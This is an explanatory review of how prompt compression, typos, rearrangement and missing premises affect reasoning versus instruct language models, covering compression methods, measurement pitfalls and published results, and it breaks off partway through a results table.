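# Do reasoning models cope worse than instruct models with compressed, malformed or incomplete prompts?

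## What is being compared, and how is the loss measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (whole words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and writes its reply one token at a time, with everything written so far as input for the next. Two kinds of model are widely used. An instruct model answers directly or after a short explanation, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in a long intermediate text called a chain of thought. The long chain brings large gains on hard mathematics. But the prompts that people and programs send are often messier than benchmark problems. Users make typos, software deletes words from long prompts to save money, copying and pasting scrambles the layout, and sometimes a number needed to answer the question is missing.

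It isn't obvious whether reasoning models or instruct models should lose more performance when a prompt is degraded. A long chain of reasoning can help a model reconstruct a garbled sentence before answering, but it can also lead to a long, careful calculation based on a misreading. Experiments could settle the question only if they held everything except the reasoning constant, and many of them vary other things too.

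### Two kinds of model

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe the two common versions as showing the model a few worked examples and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 differ from earlier chat models in their training, which makes them produce a long chain of thought by default, without such prompting. The survey finds no obvious difference in architecture between the two groups.

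The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the difference well because its developers published every stage. All its models start from a base model, which has learned to predict text from trillions of tokens but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) train a Think model and an Instruct model from that base, using different data but the same three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded when its own answer passes a check. Think learns from examples with long thinking traces, while Instruct gets extra material on calling software functions and preference data chosen to keep answers short. Even the Instruct model has some indirect exposure to long thinking traces,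 because the shared base model was trained on some late in its own training.

A hybrid model puts both behaviours into one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and lets the user choose between them. Studies in this literature often use Alibaba's Qwen3 models for that reason. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four stages. The developers first collected problems with verified answers, removed those that an older instruct model could solve without a chain of thought, and fine-tuned on long solutions to the rest. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems. In the third stage, "thinking mode fusion", they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of long-chain and direct answers, with a flag in the prompt to indicate which to produce. The fourth stage was general reinforcement learning. When thinking is off, the template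 that wraps the user's message supplies an empty thinking block, already closed, and the model continues from there as though the thinking were over.

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode raises its scores and makes it use far more tokens. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition mathematics and reported an average of 63.1% with thinking on and 19.3% with it off. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found a much smaller gap for the same model on MMLU-Pro, a harder-than-usual multiple-choice exam, where it scored 83.3% with thinking on and 75.6% with it off. Across that study's five benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3, thinking mode used about 4.5 times as many tokens, 6,324 per problem against 1,405.

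*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines what fills the extra text by comparing thinking and instruct models from seven families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the thinking models' responses and 3–15% of the instruct models'. The gaps were similar for testing hypotheses and admitting uncertainty, but planning was about equally common in both groups on two standard text benchmarks. More frequent self-correction could help with damaged prompts, since a model that misreads a question has to notice its mistake and back up.

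Hybrid models can still reason with thinking switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in this mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen3-8B wrote longer answers (958 tokens on average against 703) and used words like "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in all, while the older model never used them. Another model, asked to judge the thinking-off outputs of three Qwen3 sizes, found reasoning in 92–100% of them. Outside the Qwen family, *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit step of inference in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. Further training can also bring thinking behaviour into the no-think mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that this accounted for much of what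 a hybrid gained from reinforcement learning in that mode.

So comparing thinking on with thinking off usually means comparing a long, trained chain of thought with a short, informal one. If damaged prompts reduce performance equally in both settings, one possible reason is that the model is reasoning in both.

### Four kinds of damage

One example is the problem *James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. How many metres does he run in a week?* Three sprints of 60 metres make 180, so three sessions make 540. Here is the same problem after each kind of damage.

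| Damage | The prompt afterwards | Original wording recoverable? | Answer recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by compression | James 3 sprints 60 metres 3 times week. How many metres week? | No | Yes, here |
| Character noise | Jmaes runs 3 sprnits of 60 metres, 3 tiems a week. How mnay metres does he run in a week? | Almost always | Yes |
| Reversible rearrangement | How many metres does he run in a week? James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. | Exactly | Yes |
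| Missing premise | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week. How many metres does he run in a week? | No | No |

Prompt compression shortens a prompt before the model reads it, usually by deleting words that a scoring method judges dispensable. The retention ratio is the share of tokens kept. If each word counts as one token, the compressed version above keeps 12 of 20, a ratio of 0.6, and still includes every number. At a ratio of 0.4, the result might be *James sprints 60 metres week. How many metres?* Both 3s are gone, so the answer, 540, can no longer be worked out. Deletion always loses some information permanently, but whether the prompt can still be answered correctly depends on which words were deleted. A reader who sees only the shortened prompt may not be able to tell whether it can.

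Character noise and rearrangement both keep the facts in the prompt but put them in a form less familiar from training, which makes the prompt harder for the model to read. Character noise here means typos that leave the meaning intact, such as "sprnits", which a person can read easily because the neighbouring letters and words show what it must be. It excludes typos that destroy information, such as one that turns 60 into 90 and so changes the question. Rearrangement includes putting the question first, reversing the word order, or placing one word per line, and anyone who knows the rule can undo it exactly.

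A missing premise is a fact without which the question has no single answer. For example, if a problem asks how far James runs each week but omits the length of a sprint, a solver can work out only that the distance is nine times that length. The problem is still grammatical and reads like a school exercise, so a reader finds the gap only by trying to solve it.

These categories can overlap. If compression deletes the 60, the problem is missing a premise, but a compression benchmark will normally still count 540 as the correct answer. It will then mark a model wrong for pointing out that the sprint length isn't given, and mark another right for a lucky guess or for remembering the problem from its training data. This hardly matters at mild compression but could matter a good deal at severe compression. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model misread the prompt or the question had become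 unanswerable.

### Drop, relative drop and extra drop

For the first three kinds of damage the natural measure is the fall in accuracy. Write *A* for accuracy on clean prompts and *A′* for accuracy on the same questions after damage. Then

drop = *A* − *A′*, in percentage points

relative drop = (*A* − *A′*) / *A*

extra drop = the reasoning model's drop − the instruct model's drop

A positive extra drop means that the reasoning model lost more points than the instruct model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reasoning model falls from 95% to 80% and an instruct model from 70% to 58%. The drops are 15 and 12 points, so the extra drop is +3 and the reasoning model looks more fragile. But the instruct model lost more relative to its starting score, 17.1% (12 out of 70) compared with 15.8% (15 out of 95). If the loss is measured by the relative increase in errors, the reasoning model looks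 more fragile again, because its error rate quadruples from 5% to 20%, while the instruct model's grows by less than half, from 30% to 42%.

All of these measures are valid. The absolute drop is how many more answers in a hundred will fail for a user, and the relative drop is the share of a model's clean score that is lost. They compare two models differently whenever the models' clean scores differ, which is nearly always the case in this field because reasoning models are trained to score higher. A claim that one kind of model is more robust is stronger if it holds on both measures, and it means little unless the clean scores are reported with it.

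On multiple-choice tests, a model can score above zero by guessing alone. Althoubi corrects for this by assuming that a model can answer some questions and guesses evenly on the rest. An accuracy *a* with chance rate *c* then implies that it can answer a fraction (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) without guessing. With four options, that fraction falls from 93% to 73% for the invented reasoning model, a relative loss of about a fifth. For the instruct model it falls from 60% to 44%, a relative loss of more than a quarter. The correction widens the gap between the two relative losses, although the raw scores are unchanged. It is rough, because real models have partial knowledge, but it shows how much the choice of scale can affect the comparison.

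That study also shows, on a related question, how raw point changes can mislead. Taking a majority vote over eight answers on MATH-500 gave non-reasoning and reasoning models almost the same gain as a share of their room to improve (0.249 and 0.250). In points, non-reasoning models gained about three times as much (3.5 against 1.1), because reasoning models had less room to improve. Althoubi says an earlier version of the paper mistook this gap for a real difference in benefit.

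### Why a missing premise calls for abstention

Accuracy is no longer a useful measure once the 60 is removed from the question. If the answer key is still 540, a model can only score by guessing the missing number or remembering the original problem. If the key is blank, any number is marked wrong and every model scores zero, including one that immediately noticed the omission.

A user would want the model to abstain, either by saying that the question cannot be answered as posed or by asking how long the sprints are. The score is the share of incomplete prompts on which the model does this. The share of complete prompts on which it abstains must also be reported, because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the incomplete ones while being useless. Some replies fall in between. "540, assuming each sprint is 60 metres" states its assumption but still gives an answer, and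 "nine times the sprint length" is correct algebra without a number. A test needs a rule, set in advance, for counting these replies, and two tests with different rules can give different abstention rates for the same model.

A difference in abstention and a drop in accuracy also measure different things. A model can lose almost no accuracy when prompts contain typos and still make up a sprint length every time a prompt omits one.

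### What can spoil a comparison

The most common problem is that the two models differ in more than reasoning. Althoubi notes that they usually also differ in training data, post-training procedure, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and size. The tokenizer matters especially for typos, because different tokenizers split a misspelled word into different fragments. Althoubi's own token counts show how much such differences can distort a figure. With the weights held fixed, reasoning used 4.5 times as many tokens. The ratio was 6.6 when all four reasoning models were compared with all four non-reasoning ones, because one of the reasoning families happened to be wordy and one of the non-reasoning families terse.

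The token cap, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in a test, including its chain of thought, can also distort results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how an evaluator reuses a cap that was ample for non-reasoning models. The reasoning model reaches the cap before it gives an answer, and the scoring script records a zero for a problem the model might have been close to solving. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0.272 because thinking mode had been left on. The model scores about 0.92 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. That error was large enough to notice, but a cap that lowered accuracy by five points would look like a real effect.

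A token limit is more likely to lower the accuracy of reasoning models, because they tend to write longer answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged about 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066. Limiting Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens cut its accuracy from 72.23% to 53.48%, even though the prompts were intact.

A length cap is more of a concern with damaged prompts, because the damage itself may lengthen the response. A model might get 90% of its finished answers right whatever the state of the prompt. If the cap cuts off 2% of its responses to clean prompts and 12% of its responses to damaged ones, its measured accuracy falls nine points, from 88.2% to 79.2%, with no loss of skill. Something similar happened in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), where models evaluated chains of logical operators, some standard and some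 invented for the test. With a cap of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar operator and 44% on an unfamiliar one, because the unfamiliar operators led to longer answers, which the cap cut short. In the paper's final results, GPT-4o scores 100% on that unfamiliar operator. GPT-4o is an instruct model, so the problem isn't limited to reasoning models.

Evaluators disagree about how to score responses cut off by the token cap. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its answers to a binary addition task, depending on the input format. The paper counted these answers as wrong; excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 points at some problem sizes. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) instead excludes such responses to avoid penalising long-winded models unfairly. Counting them as wrong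 lowers the model's score because of the cap, while excluding them probably removes harder questions, where chains run longest, and so inflates the score. It is better to raise the cap until few responses reach it, and to report how many still do. Even with a generous cap of 32,768 tokens, Althoubi found that under 1% of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses were cut off on MATH-500 but 9.2% were on AIME, a harder competition set. With thinking off, the AIME figure was 6.8%.

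A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the scoring script can't read it. Gemma-3-12B, a Google instruct model, often answered multiple-choice science questions with a computed value instead of the required letter. About 7% of its responses on one benchmark were unusable for that reason, and excluding them raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 38.6%. Prompt damage can plausibly make this worse, since a compressor may delete an instruction such as "reply with a single letter", or a rearrangement may make it easy to miss, so that the model solves the problem but answers in the wrong format. As a safeguard, Althoubi required, before looking at the results, that the two arms produce readable answers at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

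Scores near 100% hide damage, because questions can become harder for a model without many becoming hard enough for it to fail. A drop from 98% to 97% may reflect an easy test more than a robust model. Scores near zero are also a problem, since a model at 5% can lose at most five points. One partial remedy is to take only the questions that both models answer correctly when the prompt is clean, and count how many each then gets wrong. This leaves less data. When Althoubi made an analogous restriction, to problems on which both modes went wrong at least twice, one of the ten comparisons had only seven problems left and had to be dropped.

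Samples are often too small to show a reliable difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 98.7% with thinking on and 93.5% with it off on 77 questions from an official law-school admission test. The 5.2-point gap comes from four questions that the model got right only with thinking, and there were none that it got right only without. The usual test for paired results uses only those four questions. If thinking made no difference, the chance that all four would favour the same setting is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. On 1,037 questions, a smaller gap of 3.4 points was statistically significant (p < .001).

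Measuring an extra drop takes even more data, because it combines four accuracies, each with its own noise. If the invented scores from earlier (95, 80, 70 and 58) came from 100 questions each, and we treat them as independent, the standard error of the extra drop is about 8 points, so an extra drop of +3 can't be distinguished from zero. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error is 2.6 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them pair by pair usually reduces this error, but differences of two or three points on a few hundred questions are still weak evidence.

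### Which comparisons isolate reasoning

The best design runs one set of weights twice, with thinking on and then off, over the same clean and damaged prompts. Size, tokenizer and training history are then identical, so if one mode loses more on the damaged prompts, the difference has to come from the mode. Althoubi advises holding the weights fixed wherever possible. Many models allow this. Of the 21 open models that *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tests on images and video, 13 have an official thinking mode.

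The switch needs checking, though. Althoubi mentions an earlier researcher, Utkarsh Bahuguna, whose hosting service accepted the instruction to turn thinking off but did not apply it, so both conditions gave the same output. A thinking budget of zero may also differ from thinking off. For several models in *S1Arena-MM*, the two use slightly different prompts, and accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the zero budget. Some models offer only an adaptive mode. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a logic benchmark, pairs three models with their non-thinking counterparts in different ways: V4-Flash with thinking enabled or disabled, MiniMax-M3 with adaptive thinking or none, and Qwen3-30B as two separately released models. Under adaptive thinking, the amount of reasoning may change when the prompt is damaged, which makes it less clear what the comparison holds fixed.

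The next best comparison is between two models trained from the same base model, such as Olmo 3 Think and Instruct. Alibaba also moved towards separate models after its first Qwen3 release. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has no switch for turning reasoning off. The models in such pairs share a good deal, but their post-training data differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. If Olmo 3 Instruct handled a clipped prompt better, its extra practice with function calls or its training for brevity might be the cause. The reasoning model may also do worse even on clean prompts. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 does much worse than the Instruct version on plain factual questions.

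There is a case for using both designs. Switching thinking on and off in one model isolates the effect of writing a long chain, but it doesn't remove what reasoning training did to the weights, which can be substantial. Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models from one base on the same collection of mathematics problems: one on long-chain answers only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture. On MATH500, the direct-answer model scored 53.1%. The mixed model with thinking off scored 77.4%, and its "direct" answers ran to nearly 3,000 tokens. The measured benefit of reasoning was about 9 points when thinking was switched on in the mixed model, but more than 30 points between the two models trained on a single answer type. For the same reason, a switch could underestimate any extra drop that reasoning models show on damaged prompts.

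Comparisons of unrelated models come last. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a Llama instruct model, for example, can show a buyer which copes better with typos, but not whether the chain of thought contributed to the difference. Testing more models helps somewhat, since a pattern that recurs across many families is less likely to be an accident of one, but differences between families can still outweigh the effect of reasoning. In Althoubi's study of eight models, every exception to the predicted ordering came from comparing a Gemma model with an Olmo model.

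## What does prompt compression remove, and what does a reasoning task lose?

A model can answer a compressed prompt reliably only if the words it needs survive. The studies that measure which words compressors delete rely mostly on instruct models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they include no reasoning models. They can't show whether reasoning models lose more accuracy than instruct models, but they do show what text either kind of model would have to work from.

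### Three ways to choose what to delete

Selective Context, which Yucheng Li proposed in 2023, deletes the predictable parts of a prompt. A small language model reads the prompt from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The token's self-information, in bits, is

*I*(*x*ₜ) = −log₂ *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of self-information, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. The program drops the tokens, phrases or whole sentences with the least self-information until the prompt is short enough. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLMLingua* that natural language is redundant, so removing what a model could have predicted should barely affect its understanding.

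Here is the first sentence of the sprint problem with invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability | Self-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| James | 1/1024 | 10 |
| runs | 1/64 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| sprints | 1/512 | 9 |
| of | 1/2 | 1 |
| 60 | 1/16 | 4 |
| metres | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| times | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| week | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the program leaves the question alone and deletes every word in this sentence that carries less than 2.5 bits. The result is *James runs 3 sprints 60. How many metres does he run in a week?* This keeps 14 of the 20 words, a mild retention ratio of 0.7, but it loses the second 3, because a small number was fairly predictable at that point in the sentence. The right answer is 540, but someone who reads only the short version will multiply 3 by 60 and answer 180, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

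Two bits means the small model would have guessed the number correctly one time in four. A wrong guess would do no harm for a word like "of" but would make the answer wrong for the number of training sessions, and self-information doesn't measure that difference.

LLMLingua scores tokens by perplexity, which for a single token is just 1/*P*, or 2 to the power of its self-information. Given the same small model and the same preceding text, the two measures rank tokens in the same order. The main addition is a separate budget for each part of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that the instruction and the question bear directly on the answer, whereas a long prompt often contains several worked examples that largely repeat one another. If *L* is the number of tokens and *τ* the retention ratio, the ratio for the examples is whatever the other parts leave over:

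*τ*(examples) = [*τL* − *τ*(instruction) *L*(instruction) − *τ*(question) *L*(question)] / *L*(examples)

Their experiments set the ratio at 0.85 for instructions and 0.9 for questions. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt has 100 tokens in the instruction, 100 in the question and 1,800 in the examples. A target ratio of 0.2 allows 400 tokens. The instruction takes 85 and the question 90, which leaves 225 for the examples, or one in eight of their original tokens. If the sprint problem were the question, it would keep 18 of its 20 words and probably lose only words like "a" and "times".

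The program meets the budget in two steps. It first keeps whole examples, starting with those of highest perplexity, until they fill about twice their allowance, and gives any spare tokens to the instruction and question. It then splits the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and keeps only tokens whose perplexity exceeds a threshold *γ*, set so that each segment reaches its target ratio. When it scores a segment, the preceding text is already shortened.

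Each deletion changes the scores of the words after it. *DAC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most tokens whose self-information shifted sharply during compression came straight after a deleted token. In the sprint problem, "times" is almost certain after "3" but would be a surprise directly after "60 metres". A program that scores the text only once may therefore delete both "3" and "times". The paper also found that self-information values from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters correlated at 0.835, on average, with those from the 72-billion version, so a larger scoring model would probably delete many of the same words.

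LLMLingua-2 replaces these scores with a trained classifier. Kummer (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, describes it as an encoder, a model that reads the text in both directions at once, with a linear layer on top. The encoder turns token *i* into a vector *h*ᵢ, and the layer computes

*p*ᵢ = softmax(*W h*ᵢ + *b*)

which gives one probability for keeping the token and another for deleting it. The training labels come from GPT-4, which shortened a collection of meeting transcripts. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability that the classifier gave to GPT-4's choice. To compress a prompt of *L* tokens, the program keeps the *τL* tokens with the highest keep probability. A predictable number can survive this method, since surprise plays no direct part in it. Whether it does survive depends on how well lessons from meeting transcripts carry over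 to arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that training on one such dataset generalises well.

### How much does mathematics lose?

Compression seems to do little harm when the prompt is full of worked examples. On the GSM8K word problems, Jiang and colleagues measured 78.85% accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the full prompt and 77.33% after LLMLingua had compressed it twentyfold. Nearly all of the deleted text came from the examples, and the model scored 48.75% with no examples. Selective Context, another compression method, scored 44.20% after fifteenfold compression, which is worse than giving no examples. Part of LLMLingua's advantage comes from compressing some parts of the prompt more than others. At fivefold compression, using the same ratio for every part lowered accuracy from 79.08% to 73.62%.

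A bare word problem has no such padding. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LLMLingua-2 to cut 250 GSM8K problems to about half their length, without adding any worked examples. They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an instruct model that generates text by diffusion. It starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model solved 52.0% of the full problems and 25.6% of the compressed ones. It solved 69 problems only when they were uncompressed and 3 only when they were compressed, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

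The experiment limited replies to 128 tokens, which is tight for a problem with several steps and may have lowered both scores. It isn't clear that the limit hurt the compressed prompts more, because replies tended to get shorter as compression increased in Jiang and colleagues' tests. It is also unclear how much diffusion matters, because Huang and colleagues did not rerun the ordinary left-to-right models from an earlier study under matched conditions. LLaDA answered 24% of the problems correctly in both forms, close to the 22% from that study.

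They also report that summarisation held up well, but on weaker evidence. They used BERTScore, which measures closeness of meaning, to compare each summary of a compressed text with the model's own summary of the full text. The scores were 0.944 for news and 0.910 for conversations, but a summary that lost one important figure could still score that well. When LLaDA tried to restore the shortened word problems, its versions scored 0.936 against the originals, so mathematics would also look robust if BERTScore were the only measure.

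Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of task on one model, Qwen2-7B, at a retention ratio of 0.5. Their mathematics prompts included worked examples.

| Compressor | GSM8K score (full prompt: 75.21) | Share lost | Summarisation score (full prompt: 28.52) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | 61.33 | 18% | 24.90 | 13% |
| LLMLingua | 72.86 | 3% | 24.80 | 13% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 67.85 | 10% | 25.82 | 9% |

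The two scores measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Only Selective Context lost clearly more on mathematics, while LLMLingua lost more on summaries. LLMLingua-2's largest loss among these tasks was on questions about several documents, where its score fell by 27%, from 49.71 to 36.17. The amount of spare text in the prompt seems to matter at least as much as whether the task is mathematical, and a short problem in which every number appears only once is about the worst case for compression.

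### Does code survive better than numbers?

Johnson (2026, *The Perplexity Paradox*) argues that code does survive compression better than reasoning problems. On prompts matched for length, code tasks scored 0.70 for quality at a retention ratio of 0.3, while reasoning tasks scored 0.10. At a ratio of 0.6, both scored at least 0.99. Johnson's explanation, which fits the sprint example, is that Python keywords such as "def" are unusual to a language model trained mostly on prose, so they get high perplexity and the compressor keeps them. A number in a word problem appears where a number is predictable, so it gets low perplexity and the compressor removes it.

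The measurements behind this explanation are limited. Johnson scored 723 tokens, of which 54 were numbers. The numbers had a mean perplexity of 9,195 (standard deviation 58,973), and ordinary content words had a mean of 11,697 (standard deviation 108,283). If we treat the tokens as independent, the gap of about 2,500 has a standard error of about 13,000, so we can't distinguish it from zero. Function words such as "the" averaged 1,652, which suggests the compressor would usually delete them before the numbers. A count of how many numbers the compressor deleted would be better evidence than these averages, which a few extreme tokens can dominate.

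The paper's explanation relies on perplexity, but the contrast between code and reasoning came from tests with LLMLingua-2, which doesn't select tokens by perplexity. The paper offers only predictions for the other compressors.

The claim that code tolerates compression is too broad, because code did badly in one of Johnson's own tests. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks described in plain English, the pass rate fell from 54.7% with the full prompt to 32.3% at a retention ratio of 0.6 and 23.3% at 0.5. The drop at 0.5 is a relative loss of 57%, slightly more than LLaDA lost on word problems at a similar ratio, although the models differ. Code may have done badly here because an English description of a program contains little syntax for a compressor to preserve.

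At ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, many programs failed because they lacked the expected function name. Johnson's best experiment added the function's signature (its name and inputs) back to the compressed prompt. This raised the pass rate from 5.3% to 39.3% and cut the rate of undefined-name errors from 86.1% to 6.1%. A few deleted words therefore accounted for much of the loss. But the experiment covered coding tasks, so it doesn't show that missing numbers explain the losses in mathematics. One could test this by putting the deleted numbers back into compressed word problems and measuring how much accuracy returned.

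### Can a model rebuild the prompt before answering?

If a compressed prompt is merely hard to read, a model could restore the full text and then answer from that. Jiang and colleagues showed examples of GPT-4 restoring text. It recovered all nine steps of a worked solution from one compressed prompt, and seven steps, with some calculation errors, from a version compressed using a weaker scoring model. GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled, which they took as a sign that the ability might emerge only in more advanced models. Worked solutions are relatively easy to restore, though, because each step tends to repeat numbers from the one before.

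Restoration works much less well for *James runs 3 sprints 60*. The natural restoration is "James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres", which is fluent but still leads to 180. A model can restore only what the surviving words imply or what it remembers from training. Restoration can therefore help when compression has removed grammar, but if a fact has been removed, the restored text may hide that it is missing.

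Huang and colleagues had LLaDA rebuild each of their compressed word problems and then answer the rebuilt version. Those answers matched its answers to the original problems 35.2% of the time, compared with 35.6% for answers given directly from the compressed problems, so rebuilding did not improve agreement. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, since the model can repeat a wrong answer.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, where they ask whether explicit linguistic rules can replace model-based scoring. They started with 42 hand-written rules, such as keeping names and negations or removing relative clauses, and used language models to combine and revise them over 30 generations. The finished compressors need only a standard grammar parser. The one for mild compression scores numbers above every other word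 class, including names and nouns, so it would favour all three numbers in the sprint problem however predictable they were. But Ma and colleagues did not test it on mathematics, and they warn that they have not validated their rules on mathematical notation.

Their tests cover reading comprehension and questions about long texts. In the direct condition, a model answers from the compressed text. In the reconstruction condition, a second model first rebuilds the passage, and the answering model sees only the rebuilt version. Three instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, were each used in both roles. The table gives average accuracy for the rule-based compressors, with the direct score before the reconstruction score. The retention ratios here are the share of words kept.

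| Test | Ratio 0.67 | Ratio 0.40 | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (school reading exams) | 86.0 → 82.5 | 69.5 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 56.6 | 59.5 → 56.5 |
| Qasper (research papers) | 62.5 → 33.0 | 54.0 → 28.0 | 46.5 → 32.5 | 39.5 → 26.5 |
| Multi-doc QA (several documents) | 62.5 → 33.9 | 57.0 → 38.5 | 51.0 → 34.5 | 43.0 → 36.5 |
| LongMemEval (chat histories) | 42.9 → 54.0 | 49.5 → 52.0 | 48.5 → 49.5 | 44.5 → 47.0 |

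Reconstruction helped mainly on the chat histories. Gemma benefited most, gaining 6 to 27 points across the four ratios. Qwen gained at three ratios and lost 16 points at the other, while Llama gained at two and lost at two. Each model answered only about 67 questions per test, so one question is worth about 1.5 points. Outside the chat histories, Llama gained 15 points on RACE at a ratio of 0.40 and 9 on Multi-doc QA at 0.17, but no other gain exceeded 3 points.

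Reconstruction helped on chat histories with LLMLingua-2 as well as with the rule-based compressors. With LLMLingua-2, it raised the average by 7 to 12 points at three of the four ratios. But on two other sets of questions about long texts, reconstruction lowered accuracy for all seven compressors at every ratio tested.

The scores are also hardest to interpret on the chat histories. Direct accuracy with the rule-based compressors was about the same at a ratio of 0.17 as at 0.67, even though the shorter version contained only a quarter as many words. Many of the answers may therefore not have depended on the history. A standard measure of word overlap with the reference answers never rose above about 6% on this test, compared with 30% to 44% on Qasper at the mildest compression. GPT-5.4-mini judged which answers were correct, and human reviewers agreed with 83% of a sample of its verdicts.

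Part of the damage on Qasper and Multi-doc QA may come from the rebuilding model's output limit of 4,096 tokens. The original passages averaged roughly 5,500 and 9,100 tokens by the paper's conversion rate, so the model often could not reconstruct them in full. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the chat histories also exceeded it, at roughly 6,100 tokens, and were not damaged in the same way.

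The answering model in this design never received the compressed text, so it could not check a doubtful restoration against it. A reasoning model that restores the prompt in its own chain of thought still has the compressed text in its context and can revise its reading if the calculation goes wrong. That might make its restorations more useful, provided the compressed text still contains the words needed to solve the problem.

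## Do reasoning models lose more than instruct models when the prompt is compressed?

No published experiment appears to give one model the same compressed prompts with thinking on and then off. The closest studies compare models that also differ in other ways, and their results conflict. In the largest study, one of the two "reasoning models" worked under a very tight token cap and the other had its thinking mode switched off, so the study is weak evidence for its apparent finding that reasoning models lose more.

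### Deleting words by part of speech

A popular piece of advice for cutting the cost of using a language model is to save tokens by leaving out small words, known as caveman style. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tests this advice with a filter that labels each word with its part of speech and deletes whole classes of words. Unlike LLMLingua, the filter ignores how predictable a word is, so it treats a number the same way wherever it appears. Here is the sprint problem at each level, assuming the filter labels every word correctly.

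| Level | What the filter does | The prompt afterwards | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Keeps everything | James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. How many metres does he run in a week? | 400 |
| Telegraphic | Drops articles, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and verbs like "can" | James runs 3 sprints 60 metres, 3 times week. How many metres does he run week? | 300 |
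| Keyword-only | Keeps nouns, verbs and numbers | James runs 3 sprints 60 metres 3 times week metres does run week | 200 |
| Noun skeleton | Keeps nouns and numbers | James 3 sprints 60 metres 3 times week metres week | 150 |
| 15-token budget | Keeps the first 15 tokens of the noun skeleton | The same, since only 10 words are left | 20 |

All three numbers remain at every level, although the last level could cut some from a longer problem. The filter mostly removes words that relate the numbers to one another. The telegraphic level removes "than", and the keyword-only level removes "more", "fewer", "not" and "how many".

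Adeyemi and colleagues ran eight models on 11,465 questions from five benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In a second arm of the study, they left the questions intact and told the models to reply in the clipped style. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the filter shortened the question.

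| Model | Full | Telegraphic | Drop (points) | Share lost | Keyword-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 9% | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 15.4 | 17% | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 30.6 | 40% | 8.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1 | 42.2 | 22.9 | 35% | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 51% | 6.2 |
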